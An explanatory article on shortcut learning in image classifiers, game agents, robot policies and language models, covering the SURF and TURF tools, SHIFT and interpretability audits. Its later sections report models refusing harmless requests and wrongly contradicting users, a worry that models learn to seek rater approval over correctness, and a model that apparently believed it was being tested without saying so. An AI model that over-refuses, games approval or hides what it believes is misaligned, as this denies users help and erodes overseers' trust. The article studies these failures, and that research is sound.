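Removing the shortcut increases the error from 0 to 2 for people like the first input and reduces it from 4 to 2 for people like the second. Overall accuracy rises or falls depending on how common each kind is. In general, the weight on the shortcut is

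*w* = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ),

where Π keeps only the directions in which the training examples vary. Here that is 2/(1 + 1) = 1. Removing the shortcut tends to do harm when it has a similar relation to the target in the directions that training did not cover. Khani and Liang prove that a balanced dataset doesn't rule this out.

Their analysis also shows how reliance on a second shortcut can actually increase, which doesn't happen in Alavi's model. In an example with two shortcuts, the model gives each a weight of 2/3. Removing one raises the weight on the other to 1.

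They tested the idea on photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the shortcut was a yes-or-no entry for earrings, given to the network alongside the photograph:

| Group | Share of people | Accuracy with earrings entry | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
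| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

One group gained nearly 26 points and another lost nearly 11, although the overall loss was one point. The networks had only 1,000 labelled photographs, and in a similar test on handwritten digits, the loss from removing the shortcut shrank as the training set grew. Earrings may be visible in the photographs, so the second network could still have used them.

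Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy with *self-training*. They used the network with the earrings entry to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a network without the entry on both those labels and the original ones. The second network's overall accuracy was 83.2%.

### When is context legitimate evidence?

The linear example assumes that the core features determine the answer exactly. In real pictures, the object may be small or blurred, and then even an ideal classifier would use the background. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of each appear on their usual background. A water background then multiplies the odds that the bird is a waterbird by 0.95/0.05 = 19. If the bird itself is unrecognisable, a model that uses the background is right 95% of the time, while one that ignores it is right only 50% of the time.

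Suppose that the bird's outline favours "landbird" by 9 to 1. With water behind it, the combined odds are still about 2 to 1 for "waterbird", which is the best answer as long as the link holds. But at a lake where both kinds of bird are equally common, nine out of ten such birds are landbirds, and the model mislabels them as waterbirds.

In Alavi's experiments, the accuracy lost by ignoring context varied between tests. On Waterbirds with a watermark, randomising both shortcuts lowered accuracy on the usual mix by less than one point, because the birds are easy to see. The loss was much larger in a test with small pictures of cats and dogs and four planted shortcuts. Ordinary training reached 99.2% on the usual mix and 0% on the worst group. The animals alone allowed only about 73% accuracy, and randomising all four shortcuts brought the worst group to 70.9%. On a combination of the usual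 mix and pictures with every shortcut reversed, the corrected model would be more accurate than the ordinary one once reversed pictures made up about a quarter of the total.

Viviano's team also tested their methods on data without a planted link between hospital and disease. Masked training lowered the AUC for enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.90, and for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50. This supports keeping context when conditions won't change, although the shuffled pixels may have harmed the networks in other ways. Tight lung masks had a similar but much smaller effect. Müller and Berens found that the strength of the link also matters. On handwritten digits, correction helped little when the shortcut matched the label up to 85% of the time, but the gains were clearer at 95% and above.

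Using context makes most sense when the model will be used in one place, the link between object and context is stable there, the object is often unclear, and mistakes on unusual cases do little harm. A fixed wildlife camera might meet these conditions. Ignoring context is better when the model will be used in new places, when the link comes from how someone collected the data, or when the unusual cases matter most. For example, a detector for collapsed lungs should work on patients who don't yet have a chest drain.

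Who uses the model's answer also matters. A doctor who already knows that a patient comes from a high-risk ward will count that fact twice if the model has inferred it from the X-ray. Where context is useful, a developer can supply it separately from the image, as SpeciesNet does with the camera's country.

### A test protocol

Each of these steps can catch a failure that the others may miss:

1. Repeat the original intervention on the corrected model, using the same test pictures and controls. This catches a fix that raises accuracy but leaves part of the dependence. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a classifier that had learned to associate a small patch with cars. Adding the patch to pictures of other things changed 33.5% of its answers before correction and about 10% afterwards, compared with 1.2% for a model that had never learned the shortcut. Its accuracy on cars rose from 48.3%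 to 80.5%, which might have looked like success.

2. Change several suspected shortcuts, one at a time and together, and record the scores as well as the answers. This catches a second shortcut that the first one had been outvoting. It also catches shortcuts that stand in for one another. When Alavi gave a network eight of them, changing one at a time so rarely altered an answer that a test based on answers found nothing in three of five runs. A test based on scores found all eight.

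3. Test on data from a source that played no part in training, such as another hospital. This can catch shortcuts that nobody thought to list. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the usual tests only confirm that a model avoids the known ones. A fall in accuracy might also come from different equipment or patients, so it is a reason to investigate further. A new source can share the old shortcut too, so a good result doesn't replace the first two steps.

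4. Report accuracy for every group, with the number of examples. This catches harm that an average hides, such as the 11-point loss for people with both lipstick and earrings. The worst group alone isn't enough, because it can improve while others decline. Small groups need a margin of error. UrbanCars has 125 test pictures per group, so an accuracy of 90% has a 95% interval of about five points either way.

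5. Set aside some examples, including rare combinations, and don't use them to find the shortcut, choose settings or decide when to stop training. This catches a model that won by luck, which is a particular risk when the validation set has few minority examples. It also gives a fairer estimate of performance in new conditions. Viviano's team tuned their methods on validation data with the same reversed link as the test data, so their AUCs assume that a developer already has examples of the change to come. Pictures of the same patient or animal should stay on the same side of the split, or the model may do well on the final test by recognising individuals.

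## Does the approach carry over to agents and language models?

An *agent* is a model that chooses actions, such as a program that plays a video game or controls a robot arm. Many agents process pictures with the same kind of network as an image classifier, so they can learn the same kind of shortcut. Language models can also learn shortcuts from the wording and layout of a request. Researchers can still test a suspected shortcut in either kind of model with an intervention, but it is often harder to say which features are irrelevant.

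### A game-playing agent

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) examines an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent has to dodge enemies and spinning buzzsaws, and it earns a reward only for collecting the coin at the end of the level. At each step, its network takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the game and outputs a probability for each action. It also outputs a *value*, roughly its estimate of the chance of finishing the level.

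The researchers calculated how much each part of a hidden layer contributed to the value, and combined the layer's many channels into a few that mostly matched kinds of object, such as coins or enemies. The resulting maps explained some odd mistakes. For example, the value once jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

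To test the maps, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights to make it ignore one kind of object, then counted how many of 10,000 levels the agent failed because it hit each kind:

| Agent | Hit a buzzsaw | Hit an enemy moving left | Hit an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
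| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly affected the intended object, so the maps had identified features that the agent used. Enemies can turn around, which may explain the 0.97%. The last row shows how often an agent fails when it cannot see the buzzsaws. The edited agent failed much less often, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the maps did not show.

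The researchers also trained agents on different numbers of levels. Two people then judged whether each agent's main features were interpretable, meaning that they responded consistently to one kind of object and affected the value in a sensible way. These are averages over two agents for each number of levels:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
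| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, using irrelevant background objects to track its progress, much like a bird classifier that uses the lake in the background to identify the bird.

Hilton and colleagues propose the *diversity hypothesis* that a network tends to develop interpretable features of a certain kind if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the features the researchers could identify in the network were of objects. They call the hypothesis highly unproven, and the judgements of interpretability were subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one person called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the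 other 8.75%. But if the hypothesis is right, explanations are hardest to read in models trained on narrow data, which are also the models most likely to use shortcuts.

Training on varied levels doesn't remove every shortcut. The coin in CoinRun is always at the far right of the level, so "keep moving right" earns the reward as reliably as "get the coin". When other researchers trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. A heatmap could easily fail to show this shortcut, because moving right is a behavior with no particular location in the image.

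### Robots that go by the camera angle

A robot *policy* is a network that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. Many policies learn from Open X-Embodiment, which combines many independently made datasets and holds over a million recorded robot episodes. Each dataset has its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, so the look of a scene indicates which tasks are likely. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of these datasets. All three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in another dataset.

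The researchers measure the link between a relevant factor *u*, such as the task, and an irrelevant one *v*, such as the camera position, by

*Ī*(*u*, *v*) = 2*I*(*u*, *v*) / (*H*(*u*) + *H*(*v*)).

*H* is entropy, which measures how varied a factor is, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one factor reveals about the other. For two equally large datasets that have no tasks or camera positions in common, this becomes

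*Ī* = 4 / (*C* + 4),

where *C* is the sum of the entropies of *u* and *v* within each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one camera position, *C* is 0 and *Ī* is 1, so the camera position reveals the task completely. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common positions, every entropy is 2 bits, *C* is 8, and *Ī* falls to 0.33. The position then narrows eight possible tasks down to four, and the policy needs the instruction to choose among them.

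In simulation, Xing and colleagues trained policies on data that paired one range of camera positions with one set of object positions, and a second range with a second set. They then tested the policies on the opposite pairings. Policies relied less on the camera position when each range was wider or the two ranges were closer together. Varying the object positions helped too, except in a policy that received no written instructions.

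But more variety can make things worse. When the researchers raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own position, one policy's success on new pairings dropped to zero because the camera position now identified the exact task. Swapping backgrounds only within each label fails for a similar reason.

Xing and colleagues then tried two remedies on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a policy already trained on large robot datasets, on one task filmed with camera A and another filmed with camera B. When they asked for the second task while using camera A, the robot tended to do the first. One remedy added demonstrations with a third object, filmed with both cameras. The other used an image generator to show each training scene from the other camera's position.

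| Training data | Degree of shortcut use (0 to 1) | Success on new pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

The generated views are the closest counterpart to background swapping, because they show the same task in a setting that used to go with another task. The third object works less directly. If all four combinations of object and camera are equally common, the camera's *Ī* with the task falls from 1 to 0.4, but camera A still never appears with the second task. Yet the robot stopped relying on the camera, perhaps because the instruction was now the only way to tell apart two tasks in front of the same camera. Some of the gain may also come from having more demonstrations.

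These experiments are small, and the researchers haven't shown that the remedies work on all of Open X-Embodiment. They also don't know which shortcuts the policies trained on it use.

### When the wording is the background

A language model first learns to continue text. Developers then train it on example requests and responses to teach it behaviours such as following instructions, writing code and refusing dangerous requests. This second stage, *post-training*, usually combines many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. The requests in a dataset may share a style unrelated to that behaviour, just as photos of waterbirds may share a lake background. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models can learn to respond to the style.

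They found that Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from late 2025, would declare a correct sum incorrect and then give the same sum as the correction. The researchers reworded the question many times and asked each version 20 times:

| Question | Share of answers that said "no" |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5 equal 7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is two+five=seven? | 0% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |

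The sum stays the same, so the wording must be causing the error. But Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in which wordings caused it.

### How SURF finds misplaced behaviour

Nobody could try every wording of every question. SURF, short for Surfacing Unintended Response Failures, searches automatically. A developer describes a kind of failure, such as "contradicts a user who is right". The program also needs a long list of *attributes* that a prompt might have, such as "uses technical vocabulary" or "is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took theirs from the training prompts of an open model. The search then repeats four steps:

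1. Choose up to five attributes at random and have a language model write a prompt that has all of them. Each round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. Send the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have another model score each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Scores above 70 indicate clear failures.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts so far, and make their attributes more likely in the next round.

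The weight of an attribute *a* is the total score of the saved prompts that have it:

*w*(*a*) = Σⱼ *s*ⱼ × [prompt *j* has attribute *a*].

If two saved prompts with scores of 90 and 80 both use formal vocabulary, and one with a score of 70 mentions cars, formal vocabulary has a weight of 170 (90 + 80) and cars have a weight of 70. The next round is therefore about 2.4 times as likely to pick formal vocabulary as cars.

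The researchers ran SURF on several models that were current in late 2025, and on Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). This is the percentage of the 75 final prompts in each search that produced a failure:

| Model | Ignored distress or other needs | Contradicted the user wrongly | Refused a harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 52% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 9% | 1% |
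| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 88% | 12% | 13% |
| Tülu 3 | 100% | 85% | 97% |

SURF searches for failures, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary users would see one. But the failures recurred when the team slightly reworded the prompts that had caused them and sampled many responses. The average failure rate was still usually in the tens of per cent. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions Claude receives in Anthropic's apps, greatly reduced the failures in Claude models. Developers should therefore test a model with the instructions it will have when deployed.

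### How TURF traces a failure to the training data

A second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), looks for the training examples that could have taught the behaviour. Beforehand, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response. The program sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. For a given failure, TURF then works as follows:

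1. One model describes the bad response without knowing what was wrong with it. A second model picks the descriptions that best explain the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples".
2. The program finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how often each prompt cluster appears.
4. Of the clusters that match the failing prompt, the one with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

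SURF analyzes the text a model outputs and TURF analyzes the text it was trained on, and neither uses the model's internal activations. SURF can therefore test a model whose internals only its developer can access, but it finds only failures that show in a response. A model that gave a good answer for a bad reason would pass the test. TURF needs the full training data, which most companies keep private, and its result is a correlation. Because it uses raw counts, an attribute could rank highest just because it is common throughout the training data.

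Murray and colleagues applied TURF to Tülu 3 because Ai2 has published its post-training data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in answer to formally worded questions unrelated to programming. Using TURF, they found that 831 out of 1,000 formal prompts came from coding datasets. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

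Another case involves LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. 65% of its responses use a Python library called sympy. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these responses it makes up the library's output. To test the link, the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another dataset without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 used sympy 50% more often and got fewer answers right. The habit survived a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

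In a third test, the researchers reformatted 1,500 logic questions to look like Tülu 3's training examples for extracting data from text, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The same change had little effect on Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, so the new format probably did not simply make the questions harder.

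### Removing 250 examples

A more direct test is to change the training data and train again. One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to disagree with users who are wrong. Around 250 of them ask when someone invented a thing they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the response rejects the premise. Tülu 3 learned to reject true premises in the same format too, and denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod.

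Every question in this format has a false premise, so the format predicts "reject" as well as the facts do. In Waterbirds terms, the data is missing a minority group, which here is questions in the same format with true premises. The two obvious remedies are to remove the 250 examples or to add questions from the missing group. If 250 were added, the format would no longer help predict the right answer.

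Murray and colleagues trained a series of models with different numbers of each kind of example. Both remedies reduced the rejection of true claims, and every model still rejected over 90% of the false ones, so the correction preserved the behaviour the developers wanted. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts lowered the rejection of true claims further. Those prompts therefore contributed to the fault too, and a developer who inspected only the 250 examples would have missed part of the cause.

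This is good evidence that changing the training data can correct a language model as well as an image classifier. But the retrained models did not go through the full later stages of training with rewards. In Tülu 3, those stages strengthened some learned habits and weakened others, and the researchers couldn't predict which. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all picked up the correlations tested, so using a larger model doesn't remove the problem.

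### When no example separates the shortcut from the label

To add balanced examples, the developer must have them or write them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for cases where that isn't possible. Like the method Ahsan's team used on image classifiers, SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders to split a network's activations into features. But people choose which features to remove by judging what each one means, instead of using labelled examples to find them.

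The test task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was built on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's error on the training data. For a feature *a* and a text *x*, the effect is *m*(*x* with *a* set to 0) − *m*(*x*), where *m* measures the error. Calculating this for every feature in turn would be slow, so the researchers approximated it with a version of Integrated Gradients.
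2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each important feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data with those features still at zero.

The classifier used 67 important features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

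| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The third column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, treating "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. An unbiased classifier would score about 50%. Removing single neurons worked much worse, even though the researchers used balanced data to choose them.

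SHIFT and retraining lowered the classifier's accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern from 99.3% to 95.1%, and raised it on those that break the pattern from 24.5% to 91.1%. These percentages can be calculated from the profession and gender figures because half of the test biographies fit the pattern and half break it. Accuracy on the first half is the profession figure plus the gender figure minus 50, and accuracy on the second half is the profession figure minus the gender figure plus 50.

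Other researchers have since shown that this task was too easy to be a good test of SHIFT. Sparse autoencoder features at the very start of the network mostly represent individual words, and removing just ten of these gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group. The researchers did better without sparse autoencoders, by deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a simple classifier on the biased data. This method, the text equivalent of masking out the background, reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, which is as good as SHIFT with retraining. They accept that SHIFT might still prove useful on a harder test.

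Samuel Marks, one of SHIFT's inventors, has agreed that the result makes him less confident the method will work on more complicated shortcuts. He also isn't sure it is useful for *discovering* shortcuts, and sees its value in removing a known shortcut when no labelled data can isolate it. For example, people who rate a model's answers may reward answers that look right as well as answers that are right. Marks and colleagues cite concerns that in some settings looking right and being right predict the reward equally well, so a model could learn to aim for approval. Deleting a few words wouldn't help there. How often this will happen is debatable, because a developer with the resources for a serious interpretability project could perhaps also collect examples that separate the two.

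### No outline around the irrelevant part

The biographies were easy to correct because the shortcut was confined to a short list of words. Most of Tülu 3's shortcuts can't be reduced to such a list. A formal tone, for example, runs through a whole request, so a developer can't delete it and keep the question. The developer can rewrite the request in plain language, but that may also change its meaning or difficulty, much as cutting and pasting can damage a picture. One way to check for such changes is to compare the result with a second model, as in the test with Qwen2-7B.

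Deciding what the model should have done can be even harder. A gull is a waterbird wherever it stands, so anyone who knows birds can say which answers are wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that post-training data include examples where a behaviour is right, but rarely specify where it stops being right. They gave GPT-5.1 a list of plans, such as going for a walk if it is sunny and staying in to read if it is raining, and it replied with a short program. They count this as a failure, but the list contained no specific request. A developer has to decide which response is correct in such cases before measuring accuracy for each group, and two developers could reasonably disagree.

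Desired behaviours can also conflict. A model should correct people who are wrong and agree with those who are right, but more training on one can make the other worse. This may be why wrongly contradicting users and wrongly refusing requests were among the most common failures SURF found. A developer correcting one of these behaviours should test requests where the model should show it and requests where it should not, as the researchers did with true and false inventions.

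### Interpretability tools in practice

The companies that build large language models increasingly use interpretability to investigate particular problems. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus on a complete account of how networks work. By December 2026 it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

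One of Lindsey's reasons is directly relevant to tools like SURF. Developers often check a model by reading its answers and the reasoning it writes before them. Newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down, so this check may miss more. Methods that read activations could catch what it misses, if their results are accurate.

*Natural language autoencoders* turn activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was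 being tested but its output didn't mention this.

Unlike TURF, this method can help investigate a model whose training data aren't available. In a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it. But the training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, and doesn't directly reward true ones. A fluent description of what a model "believes" therefore needs checking as much as a heatmap does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods.

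Researchers at OpenAI take several responses to the same prompt, some with an unwanted behaviour and some without, and find the sparse autoencoder features that contribute more to the unwanted responses. They then strengthen or weaken those features and count how often the behaviour appears in new responses. They tried this on a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave more broadly. Strengthening a feature may produce the behaviour even if that feature is not its usual cause, so the researchers also need to weaken it and check whether the behaviour becomes rarer.
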